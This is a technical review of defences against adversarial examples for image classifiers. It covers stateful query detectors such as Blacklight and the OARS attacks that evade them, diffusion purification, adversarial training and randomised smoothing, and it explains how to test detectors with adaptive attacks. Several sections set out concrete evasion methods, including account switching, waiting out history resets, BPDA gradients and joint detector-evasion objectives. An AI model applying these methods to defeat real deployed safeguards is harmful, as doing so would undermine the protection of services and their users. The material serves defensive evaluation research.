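Li, Shan and colleagues (2020), in an earlier version of *Blacklight*, derived an upper limit on the probability that the detector flags a pair of images. If each image has N hashes, D of which differ between the two, then for a fingerprint of S hashes and a threshold of T,

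P(flag) ≤ Σ C(N − D, k) × C(D, S − k) / C(N, S), summed over k from T + 1 to S,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With Blacklight's settings for CIFAR-10, the limit is about 1 in 31,000 for images that share a quarter of their hashes and 44% for images that share half. The rates measured in experiments were close to the limit. Blacklight therefore works well if clean images share few hashes and attack queries share most of them.

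In the 2022 tests on four image classification tasks, Blacklight detected every attack, usually within two to eight queries. It took 18 to 42 queries to detect the Boundary attack, which starts from an image of another class and gradually moves it towards the original. Blacklight rejected at least 96% of the queries in the other seven attacks, and no attacker succeeded within 100,000 queries.

An attacker can open new accounts, so a detector has to reject most of her queries. The 2019 detector kept a separate history for each account and banned the account once it found an attack. In an example from Li and colleagues, an attacker who switched accounts after each ban still received answers to 322 of her 328 queries. Blacklight compares each query with those from all accounts, so switching accounts doesn't help.

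### False alarms from near-duplicates

Legitimate users also send nearly identical images, such as frames from a fixed camera or a burst of photographs from a phone. Li and colleagues found that Blacklight rejected 0.37% of a million ImageNet photographs and 1.74% of about 554,000 frames from YouTube videos of celebrities. They had removed pixel-identical frames, so the rate on unfiltered video would be higher. A service can handle exact duplicates by returning its earlier answer, which gives an attacker no new information, but this doesn't help with near-duplicates.

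The results were much worse for fixed cameras. In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) gave Blacklight 100 sequences of 50 successive camera stills. Blacklight flagged all 100 with its CIFAR-10 settings and 96 with its ImageNet settings. Part of the gap comes from counting sequences instead of frames. If one rejected frame is enough to flag a sequence, a 1.74% rate per frame would flag about 58% of 50-frame sequences even with independent errors. The unchanging background probably explains much of the rest.

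A stricter similarity rule catches more attacks but rejects more ordinary queries. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) shows that this trade-off depends on the attack queries, the ordinary queries and the features the detector compares.

### Adding the change of output scores over time

Lee and colleagues try to distinguish attacks from camera stills by looking at the model's answers as well as the images. The model's confidence in "car" may vary a little from one still to the next, with no pattern. In an attack, each query depends on earlier answers, so the confidence tends to drift.

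Their detector begins with a similarity check that resembles Blacklight's but uses coarser quantisation, with a step of 80 instead of 50. It also rounds some values up at random and compares randomly chosen segments. It sorts similar queries into groups, and once a group contains 15 queries, it examines the scores. It takes the class that the model predicted for the first query and lists the probability of that class for every query in the group. The Ljung–Box test then checks whether each value is related to earlier ones:

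Q = n(n + 2) Σ_k ρ_k² / (n − k),

where n is the number of queries and ρ_k is the correlation between values k queries apart. A large Q is unlikely if the order of the values is random. The detector flags the group if the probability of so large a Q by chance, the p-value, is below 0.025.

Even a steady trend is hard to distinguish from chance in a very short series. Suppose the model's confidence falls by the same amount with each query, and the test uses only k = 1. For six queries, ρ₁ is 0.5 and Q is 2.4, with a p-value of 0.12. For 15 queries, ρ₁ is 0.8 and Q is 11.7, with a p-value of 0.0006.

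Lee and colleagues tested five attacks: Boundary, the faster HopSkipJump, a variant of HopSkipJump designed to evade Blacklight, Square and SimBA. They inserted the first 50 queries of an attack into a shuffled stream of 5,000 unrelated photographs and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages over the five attacks. "Tuned" means they searched for the Blacklight settings with the highest accuracy.

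| Detector | CIFAR-10: attack queries caught | CIFAR-10: clean queries rejected | ImageNet: attack queries caught | ImageNet: clean queries rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |
| Similarity and scores | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |

Blacklight's high false-positive rates reflect the choice of test data. Stills made up 29% of the clean queries, far more than most services would receive. Shuffling them also removed any natural trend in their scores, which made the new detector's task easier. However, the detector flagged none of the 100 sequences of successive stills. Those sequences came from camera feeds with largely unchanging backgrounds, so they don't show how it would handle a camera moving towards a road sign, where the model's confidence might rise steadily.

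The new detector is also slower. It needed an average of 20 queries to identify an attack on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, compared with the two to eight that Blacklight usually needed in its developers' tests. Some attacks succeed in fewer queries than that. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) tested a version of Square that randomly transformed each query. It fooled a CIFAR-10 classifier protected by Blacklight on 33% of images, and the successful attempts took two queries on average. A detector that examines scores only after 15 similar queries would not examine them in such a short attack.

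### OARS and the 2026 reply

Blacklight's developers tested attackers who knew its settings. None succeeded, because disguising their queries took so much noise that the answers no longer helped them. Feng and colleagues then succeeded with Oracle-guided Adaptive Rejection Sampling (OARS), which adapts existing black-box attacks to a detector's rejections. They applied it to six attacks and tested these on four stateful detectors, including Blacklight. The success rate of the best attacks rose from almost 0% to almost 100%.

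One stricter setting for Blacklight raised its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.9%, but every OARS attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) describes a later detector that links related queries in a graph and examines the sequence as a whole. The paper reports that this detector resists attacks better than Blacklight does.

Lee and colleagues reply that OARS succeeds on their system only by adding so much noise that the attack loses its purpose. They tested OARS versions of HopSkipJump and Boundary on 20 images from each collection, using only the similarity check. OARS used noise about twice as large as it did against Blacklight, and neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries.

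These results don't quite match the reply, because the experiment recorded no successes, with or without heavy noise. The noise was not extreme either. If the figures use the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, its typical size was 3% to 4% of the range, while Feng and colleagues allowed their finished adversarial examples to differ from the originals by 5% on a comparable measure. Noise in the search queries may well stop an attack from making progress, but that doesn't show that any successful example must be badly distorted.

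The CIFAR-10 result is also poor evidence that the new detector is stronger, because the same two OARS attacks scored 0% against ordinary Blacklight in the 2026 tests. Feng and colleagues had reported scores of 82% for HopSkipJump and 98% for Boundary against Blacklight. Their successful attacks took fewer than 3,500 queries on average, so the limit of 50,000 doesn't explain the difference. The attacks in the 2026 tests were probably badly tuned or set up differently.

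The ImageNet result is more convincing. The two attacks succeeded against Blacklight 35% and 55% of the time, roughly in line with the earlier 50% and 38%, and their success rates fell to 0% against the new similarity check. But with only 20 images, seeing no successes is consistent with a true success rate as high as 14%. Lee and colleagues also left out the two OARS attacks that had done best against Blacklight on ImageNet, with success rates of 100% and 93%, and they tested no attack designed to hide the trend in the scores. Their results give their reply some support for two attacks on ImageNet, but don't show that the full detector resists OARS in general.

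### Transferred examples, patient attackers and stored history

Query monitoring cannot detect the search for an adversarial example if the attacker runs it on a substitute model. She then sends the finished example to the service once. This often works because different models can make the same mistakes. If she trains the substitute on the service's answers, she needs queries, but they can be varied, ordinary images. If a similar model is already public, she may not need any training queries. Li and colleagues noted in 2022 that such transfers succeed much less often against large models or when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. They suggest combining Blacklight with training that makes the model resist transferred examples.

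Monitoring can still help if a transferred example fails and the attacker tries to improve it with more queries. Blacklight detected hybrid attacks of this kind after two queries on average. Blacklight becomes less reliable as attacks get shorter. In the 2020 version, Li and colleagues simulated more efficient attacks by keeping only ten queries from each recorded attack. Blacklight still detected 91% of the HopSkipJump attacks but only 48% of the Boundary attacks.

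Attackers can also avoid a match by spreading queries over time, because no service can keep its history forever. Li and colleagues tested attackers who stopped after each rejection and continued when Blacklight next cleared its store. The fastest needed 1,092 resets on average, or about three years if the store was cleared daily. Clearing it more often saves memory but shortens the attacker's wait. The 2026 detector has a similar weakness, because when it runs out of room, it discards the groups that have gone longest without a new query.

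A million Blacklight fingerprints take about 2 GB. Li and colleagues cite a volume of 300 million images a day for Facebook's content moderation. At that rate, one day's history would take about 600 GB. A separate history for each account would be smaller and would keep one user's images from getting another's rejected, but attackers could again switch accounts.

A shared history also creates a privacy risk. One-way hashes are safer to store than the images, but they still record which queries were similar. If someone uploads a private photograph and Blacklight rejects it, they can infer that another user has probably sent a nearly identical image since the last reset.

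## Making the model less sensitive to small changes

When a detector raises a false alarm, a legitimate user gets no answer. Instead of rejecting suspicious inputs, engineers can try to make the model answer correctly despite the attacker's change. They can clean the input before the model receives it, train the model on adversarial examples, or classify many noisy copies of the input and take the majority answer.

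### Compression and filtering

Input cleaning makes a simplified copy of the image, as feature squeezing does, but uses only the model's output for that copy. JPEG compression, for instance, describes each block of 8 × 8 pixels as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each one, usually rounding the finest most heavily. This rounding removes many faint changes. A denoising filter replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood, so changes that alternate from pixel to pixel largely cancel out, but a change that brightens a whole patch of pixels survives.

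Rounding also disrupts the attacker's gradient calculation, because a tiny change to a value usually leaves the rounded result the same. She can get round this with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). She runs the image through the real cleaner to find the model's loss, but calculates the gradient as if the cleaner had returned the image unchanged. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), this works fairly well against JPEG and simple filters because they alter an image so little. The paper also found that cleaning rarely restores the original image, and more often weakens or redirects the attacker's change.

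### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by starting from random noise and gradually removing it. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model to remove adversarial changes from images.

1. **Add noise.** DiffPure replaces the input x with √a · x + √(1 − a) · η, where η is random Gaussian noise and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the number of noise steps rises.
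2. **Remove it.** The diffusion model estimates the noise in the image and removes a little of it, then repeats this until it has a clean-looking image.
3. **Classify the result.** An ordinary classifier labels the purified image.

Adding enough noise makes an adversarial image and its clean original hard to tell apart, so their denoised versions should also be similar. Adding noise and then denoising doesn't require retraining the classifier or deciding which attacks to prepare for.

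Adding more noise helps against attacks, but it also destroys detail that the classifier needs. In a test in *ADBM* (2024), going from 100 to 150 steps raised robust accuracy from 42% to 49% and lowered clean accuracy from 92% to 88%. At 100 steps on a common schedule, a is about 0.90. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32 on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, about five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows to each value. But an attacker coordinates her changes across pixels. If she changes all 3,072 values of a small colour image by the full amount, the total shift is about ten times the standard deviation of the noise in that direction. The noise alone doesn't hide such a change, so the denoising has to remove it too.

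### How the claims for purification changed

Attacking a purifier directly requires the gradient through every denoising step, and calculating it can take more memory than a graphics processor has. The DiffPure paper approximated this gradient with the adjoint method. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) replaced the long denoising process with a shorter one that fits in memory and calculated the gradient through it. They also averaged each gradient over 20 random runs. The table shows robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. GDMP and ADP are purifiers similar to DiffPure, and DISCO is a different kind of denoiser.

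| Defence | Adjoint method or BPDA | Lee and Kim's strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 74.4% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

GDMP steers the denoising towards the original input so that the purified image keeps its content, but this also preserves the attacker's changes. With one form of steering, clean accuracy rose from 88% to 94%, but robust accuracy fell from 38% to 7%.

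Another problem is that the random noise can cause the same image to receive a different label each time. Suppose the system labels an adversarial image correctly in 80% of random runs. A test that purifies the image once will usually count it as a success for the defence, but an attacker who submits it ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one wrong label. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *DiffHammer* that single-run tests underestimate this risk.

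Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, also found errors in earlier gradient calculations. After correcting them and counting repeated submissions, they measured a robust accuracy below 17.2%. They argue that purification fails because the denoiser is itself a neural network whose output depends on the input, so an attacker with exact gradients can steer it towards images that the classifier gets wrong.

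Taking a majority vote over several purified copies restored some of the robustness. Kassis and colleagues then made smooth changes that spread across neighbouring pixels, and robust accuracy fell to about zero even with voting. They contrast these changes with attacks limited to a fixed distance from the original image, so this result is not directly comparable with the figures for 8/255.

Developers of purifiers have accepted much of the criticism about gradients. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) calculates exact gradients through the whole process, and *AMRM-Pure* (2026) tests a newer purifier with full gradients. Lee and Kim themselves proposed an improved purifier that repeats the cleaning eight times with increasing noise. Its robust accuracy was 55.8%, compared with 46.8% for DiffPure.

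*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that the treatment of randomness is still in dispute. Counting any wrong label in ten runs as a successful attack is strict, because a purifier that labels a clean image correctly 95% of the time still has a 40% chance of mislabeling it at least once in ten runs. The rule makes sense for a spam filter that lets senders retry without limit, but it is probably too strict for a service that stores its first answer for an image and reuses it.

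Adaptive attacks take so much computation that they limit how many images can be tested, which makes the results more uncertain. *NADD* (2026) measured robust accuracy on 512 images for this reason, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports an attack that used two A100 graphics processors for two days and started from only 64 correctly classified images. The attack reduced worst-case accuracy to 14.1% against a weakened purifier with nine diffusion steps.

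### Predictive but fragile patterns

Cleaning leaves the classifier unchanged. Understanding why classifiers react to faint changes could help engineers train less sensitive ones. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that models rely on patterns that predict the label well but are easy for an attacker to reverse.

For two classes with labels y = −1 and y = +1, a feature h is useful if its value tends to agree with the label:

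E[y · h(x)] > 0.

It is robust if this remains true after the attacker makes the worst change δ within her budget:

E[min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of y · h(x + δ)] > 0.

A non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second. Suppose a texture measure is +0.02 for every dog and −0.02 for every cat. It separates the two classes perfectly, but an attacker who can shift it by 0.03 can reverse its sign in every image. A shape measure with values of +1 and −1 would keep its sign under the same shift.

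The main experiment tested whether adversarial changes contain such features.

1. Take a photograph of a dog and choose another class at random, such as "ship".
2. Alter the photograph slightly until an ordinary model labels it "ship".
3. Label the altered photograph "ship", although it still looks like a dog, and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new model on these images alone.
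5. Test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

The random choice of class removes any link between what a person sees in the training images and their labels. The new model still did much better than guessing, so the alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in real ships, rather than meaningless quirks of the first model. In a stricter version, all dogs received the same wrong label, so a model that relied on dog shapes would misclassify real dogs. The new model still beat guessing on ordinary photographs.

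Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that kept mainly the robust features. They constructed images whose internal values in an already robust model matched those of the original images. Ordinary training on this set produced a model with some robustness. The results help explain why one adversarial example often fools several models, since models trained on similar data can learn the same fragile patterns.

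Later papers accept the experiment but question how much it explains. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether these features are as useful as they seem, because if they were, a model should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) argues that some adversarial examples exploit blind spots in one particular set of model weights instead of using such features. Fragile features probably explain many adversarial examples, but not all of them.

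### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes fragile features less useful to the model by altering the training images. It looks for model weights θ that minimise the loss after the attacker has made the worst change she can:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

Here L is the loss and f_θ is the model. The attacker maximizes the loss, the developer minimizes that maximum, and a training program alternates between the two steps.

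1. **Inner loop.** For each image in a batch, the program runs projected gradient descent, typically for ten steps, to find a change within the budget that raises the loss.
2. **Outer loop.** It calculates the loss on the altered images with their correct labels and adjusts the weights to reduce it. It then moves to the next batch and attacks the updated model.

With ten steps in the inner loop, each batch needs 11 gradient calculations instead of one. In *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024), training a ResNet-18 classifier for CIFAR-10 this way, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, took about six hours on one A100. The table compares that classifier with an ordinarily trained ResNet-18 under a strong version of projected gradient descent.

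| Budget in the test (L-infinity) | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 94.4% | 84.6% |
| 1/255 | 49.1% | 81.1% |
| 2/255 | 4.9% | 77.7% |
| 4/255 | 0.0% | 68.9% |
| 8/255 | 0.0% | 49.1% |
| 16/255 | Not tested | 12.0% |

Adversarial training does not guarantee robustness, because the inner loop finds a harmful change but not necessarily the worst one. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) warns that a model can also become resistant to the attack used in its training and stay vulnerable to others. The risk is greater if developers save time by using a single step to find each change. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compared one-step and ten-step training on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. At the smallest budget, one common one-step method reached a robust accuracy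 of 22.7%, against 23.8% for ten-step training. At the largest budget, the one-step method's accuracy fell to 0%, while ten-step training kept 4.1%.

### The best current results

Most researchers compare robust models on *RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard that tests submissions with AutoAttack and invites outsiders to try adaptive attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiled the leaderboard's results in July 2026. MeanSparse, a modification that Amini and colleagues apply after adversarial training, ranked first in all four categories.

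| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy before MeanSparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, L-infinity | 93.6% | 75.3% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, L2 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, L-infinity | 75.1% | 44.8% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, L-infinity | 78.8% | 62.1% | 59.6% |

The records and the newest models on the leaderboard date from 2024, so better models may exist elsewhere. The two figures are hard to compare because the ImageNet budget is half the usual CIFAR-10 budget.

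The last column is the safer estimate. MeanSparse finds the average value of each internal channel of the network and replaces any value close to that average with the average. Small changes in that range then have no effect, but the gradient there is also zero, which can hide a weakness from an attack without removing it. This problem is called gradient masking. Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and tested two attacks that address it. MeanSparse still improved robustness against an attack that doesn't use gradients, and an attack designed around MeanSparse removed only a little of the gain. However, they ran both attacks only on the small ResNet-18 model, not on the record-holding models.

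Larger models and more data are unlikely to raise robust accuracy to 100%. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained many models of different sizes and predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 would level off near 90%. They then showed people a sample of the images that had fooled their best model, and estimated that human accuracy would also level off near 90%. Some of the altered images no longer matched their original labels, which violated the condition that an attack must leave the correct label unchanged. Part of the remaining gap at a perturbation limit of 8/255 therefore comes from the test rather than the models.

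High robust accuracy doesn't mean that a model sorts images as people do. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) found this in ImageNet models trained against changes of up to 4/255.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing turns a classifier f into a new classifier g, which returns the class that f chooses most often when random noise is added to the input:

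g(x) = the class c with the highest P(f(x + η) = c), where η ~ N(0, σ²I).

The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every pixel. Unlike purification, the method doesn't have to remove the noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved that the answer cannot change within a certain L2 distance of the input. Certifying one image takes four steps.

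1. Classify a small number of noisy copies and note the most frequent class.
2. Classify a large new set of noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
3. Calculate a lower bound p on its true probability, for example with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 0.5, return the class with a certified radius of R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise give no answer.

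With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is about 0.64. The formula follows from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the top class from all others. The image then lies σ × Φ⁻¹(p) from that boundary. If the attacker moves it a distance r towards the boundary, the probability of the top class falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). That probability reaches one half when r equals R, so the top class keeps its majority under any smaller change.

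The number of copies limits the radius. Even if the classifier gives 100 copies the same label, the radius is only 0.75 at σ = 0.5 and 99.9% confidence. The limit rises to 1.23 with 1,000 copies and about 1.9 with 100,000. A larger σ also allows a larger radius, but the classifier then has to recognise much noisier images. Cohen and colleagues certified the correct answer within a radius of 0.5 for 49% of ImageNet test images.

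An L2 radius gives much weaker protection against changes to every pixel. A radius of 0.64 covers a change of about 3/255 to every value in a CIFAR-10 image, and covering 8/255 would take a radius of 1.74. In a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph, the same 0.64 covers less than half of one brightness level per value. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes versions that use other kinds of noise to certify regions of other shapes.

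The certificate guarantees that the answer is stable, but not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) describes adversarial inputs for which a smoothed classifier certifies the wrong class throughout the surrounding region, so a large certified radius does not show that an input is clean. Unlike a deterministic proof, the guarantee also has a small chance of being wrong because it relies on sampling.

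### Accuracy, cost and unfamiliar changes

Purification usually reduces clean accuracy less than adversarial training does. Lee and Kim compared the two on the same types of classifier, using WideResNet-28-10 for CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and ResNet-50 for ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. The table shows the best adversarially trained model in each comparison, and the lower result where they ran two attacks.

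| Method | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | ImageNet: clean | ImageNet: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 87.5% | 63.4% | 63.9% | 39.1% |
| DiffPure | 90.1% | 46.8% | 71.5% | 38.7% |
| Lee and Kim's purifier | 90.2% | 55.8% | 70.7% | 42.2% |

An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 scores about 96% on clean CIFAR-10 images, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by roughly 8 points and purification by 6. Purification looks best on ImageNet, but the attacks there ran for only 20 steps and predate the stronger ones in *DiffBreak*. Bunzel found that robust models across the leaderboard trailed ordinary models of the same architecture by an average of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet at those budgets. The comparison often relies on published accuracies from different training recipes, so small differences are unreliable.

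The methods differ far more in how much computation they need after deployment. An adversarially trained model runs as fast as an ordinary one because all the extra work is done during training. JPEG compression adds very little computation. Lee and Kim's purifier cleans each CIFAR-10 image ten times, using 470 denoising steps each time, so it runs the diffusion model 4,700 times per image. DiffPure's developers considered even their simpler version too slow for real-time tasks. Randomised smoothing needs hundreds or thousands of runs of the classifier, though a service can do them in parallel. For a car that recognises road signs, adversarial training is the most practical of the stronger methods.

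The main weakness of adversarial training is that it prepares a model for one kind of change. Some protection carries over to similar kinds. The ResNet-18 trained with an L-infinity budget of 8/255 kept a robust accuracy of 60% against L2 changes of 0.5, which amount to only about 2/255 per value when spread evenly. Large changes to a few pixels exceed an L-infinity budget of 8/255, so the inner loop never produces them, and developers can't assume that the model resists them. They can train for such changes separately. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) attacked robust CIFAR-10 models by altering at most 20 pixels, and two of those models had been trained in this way.

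Purification doesn't require choosing an attack to train against, but it also fails on some changes. DiffPure's developers found that it could not correct colour-related corruptions. Randomised smoothing gives no guarantee outside its certified radius. The sticker in the earlier example changes the image by an L2 distance of 10, more than fifteen times the certified radius of 0.64.

Combining methods can reduce robustness. Lee and Kim placed a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier whose robust accuracy was 69% on its own. Robust accuracy fell to 58% with 100 noise steps and 53% with 200. The purifier probably altered the images in ways that were absent from the classifier's training data.

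## Testing a detector against an attacker who knows it

Before anyone relies on a detector, testers should run adaptive attacks on it. According to *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), they should design these attacks after the defence is complete. If the developers later change the detector, the testers need a new attack.

### Why attacks on the undefended classifier mislead

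A standard attack produces examples with peculiarities of its own, and a detector may pick up those instead of anything that all adversarial examples share. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, found this problem in a detector called The Odds Are Odd. It calculates the lead of the predicted class, which is its logit minus the logit of another class, and measures how far that lead falls on average when random noise η is added to the image:

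s(x) = lead(x) − E[lead(x + η)].

The detector rejects the image if the fall is too large for any other class.

Suppose noise lowers a typical clean photograph's lead from 8 to 7, so s is 1. Projected gradient descent keeps pushing an image deeper into the wrong class and might reach a lead of 30, which noise cuts to 12, so s is 18. An attack that looks for the smallest possible change stops just past the boundary, where its lead might be 0.5. Noise often restores the original class, so the average lead drops to −4 and s is 4.5. A threshold of 3 catches both attacks but would miss an adversarial example with a lead of 8 that noise barely affects.

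Tramèr and colleagues made such examples on CIFAR-10. They picked a clean image of another class and altered the input, by at most 8/255 per pixel value, until its logits matched those of the chosen image. The detector's developers had reported catching 71% of attacks within that limit. It caught 17% of the new examples, and a version that used ten kinds of noise caught 10%. When the attack also averaged its gradients over random noise, the detector caught none, and every example still fooled the classifier.

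### The joint objective

Let s be the detector's score, τ its threshold and t a wrong class. In general form, an attacker who knows the detector solves

minimise over x′: ℓ(x′, t) + λ × max(s(x′) − τ, 0), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The loss ℓ is small when the classifier chooses t. The other term is zero whenever the detector accepts x′, so the search doesn't keep lowering a score that is already low enough. The weight λ balances the two terms. If λ is too small, the search ends with examples that fool the classifier but not the detector. If it is too large, the search may leave the image almost unchanged, because the detector accepts the original. Testers should therefore try a range of weights, whereas the attacks on GraphRectify used only equal weights.

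The attacker's loss must also measure success against the classifier and detector together. A 2020 defence called asymmetrical adversarial training has one detector per class. The classifier names a class, and that class's detector accepts or rejects the image. The developers' own adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then raised the highest score among the detectors for all the wrong classes, so an image could pass the "truck" detector while the classifier labelled it "ship". Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted one wrong class at a time, raised only that class's detector score, and kept the best result across all nine. At a false-positive rate of 5%, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 30% to 11%.

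### A test procedure

A full test takes seven steps.

1. **State the threat model.** Include the distance that measures the budget.
2. **Freeze the system.** Fix the threshold at a chosen false-positive rate, such as 1% or 5%, and change nothing afterwards.
3. **Run a strong attack that ignores the detector.** If the detector misses these examples, it has already failed.
4. **Attack the classifier and the detector together.** Use several losses, weights and starting points, and at least one attack that needs no gradients.
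5. **Check every example.** Measure its distance from the original, confirm that its pixel values are valid, and run it through the complete system.
6. **Repeat with another distance.** A detector that resists L-infinity attacks may fail against L2 attacks.
7. **Report the bypass rate at the chosen false-positive rate.** Count an input as a bypass if any attack in the test succeeds on it.

The counting rule in the last step can change the result a lot. Suppose one attack gets past the system on 40 of 100 inputs and another on 30, with 10 inputs in common. The better attack alone succeeds on 40 inputs, but an attacker who tries both succeeds on 60. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* therefore recommends scoring each image by the best attack on it.

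### Ten detectors in 2017

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, mainly on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They considered an attacker who didn't know the detector existed, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew how its developers had trained it but couldn't access the trained version.

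For one detector, a separate network that reads the image, they merged the classifier and the detector into a single classifier with an extra class, "adversarial". If D(x) is the detector's output, positive for images it would reject, the logit of the extra class is

z_adv = (D(x) + 1) × max_j z_j.

If the largest ordinary logit is 10, a detector output of 0.2 gives the extra class a logit of 12, so the combined model predicts that class, while an output of −0.2 gives it a logit of 8, so the model predicts an ordinary class. An attacker can then use any attack that works on an ordinary classifier against the classifier and detector together.

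The attack looks for the smallest L2 change that succeeds, so a useful detector should force the attacker to make larger changes. The table gives the average L2 distance for four of the detectors. The dropout detector runs the network several times with random parts switched off and rejects the image if the answers vary.

| Detector | Attacker unaware of it | Distance with no detector | Distance for an attacker who knows it |
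|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class (MNIST) | Caught 98.5% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate network reading the image (MNIST) | Caught 98% | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Separate network reading internal values (CIFAR-10) | Caught 81%, with 28% false positives | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Dropout (MNIST) | Caught 75% | 2.05 | 3.68 |

The network that reads internal values had caught 99% of examples from simpler attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. It did much worse against a stronger attack, though that attack wasn't designed to evade the detector either. The choice of attack therefore matters a great deal, even before anyone adapts the attack to the detector.

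Against attackers who knew them, five of the ten detectors gave no extra robustness, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data. Hiding the trained detector didn't help much either. When Carlini and Wagner trained their own copy of the extra-class model on separate data and attacked the copy, 98% of the resulting adversarial examples also fooled the original.

Some detectors relied on quirks of a particular dataset. One used an image's principal components, the directions in which a collection of images varies, ordered from most to least variation. Adversarial MNIST digits had more weight on the last components than clean digits did, because those components mostly describe border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST and which the attacks brightened. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10. Kernel density, which detectors use by treating low density as a sign of attack,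 was misleading on CIFAR-10 because 80% of the adversarial examples lay in a denser region than their originals.

Carlini and Wagner recommended that developers use strong iterative attacks, attack the detector itself, test on more than MNIST, and report at least the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. Accuracy alone is ambiguous because a detector with 60% accuracy may be useful if it never rejects a clean input, but not if it rejects many.

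Carlini and Wagner first attacked the dropout detector with the merged classifier, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They traced the failure to their own attack. The detector calculates its score from probabilities rather than logits, and probabilities vary so much in size that no single weight in the objective worked. They switched to a loss that made the image fool many randomly thinned copies of the network at once, and 98% of the attacks succeeded. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported that the detector was partly effective. The required change to the image grew, by about five times on CIFAR-10, but people still couldn't see it there.

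### How gradient masking hides a weakness

A common cause of gradient masking, which makes gradients useless to an attacker, is the softmax function. For an image with correct label y, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

∇L = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i.

If p_y is almost 1, every term is almost zero. With two classes whose logits are 20 and 5, the probability of the wrong class is about 3 × 10⁻⁷, which is small but usable. Multiplying both logits by 10 keeps the label the same but lowers that probability to about 10⁻⁶⁵, which is stored as zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The gradient is then exactly zero, so the attack has no direction to follow.

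In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) attacked a CIFAR-10 model with projected gradient descent. The attack achieved little because almost every entry in the model's gradient was zero. Dividing the logits by a constant, which cannot change any predicted label, made the same attack much more effective.

A defence called k-Winners-Take-All deliberately masks gradients. Each layer keeps only its largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which values survive and make the output jump, so the gradient describes only the small region between jumps. Tramèr and colleagues got round this by averaging the gradient over 20,000 noisy copies of the image at each step. The developers had reported 50% robust accuracy for a version that also used adversarial training. The attack reduced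 this to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves by itself, so the defence had made the model less robust.

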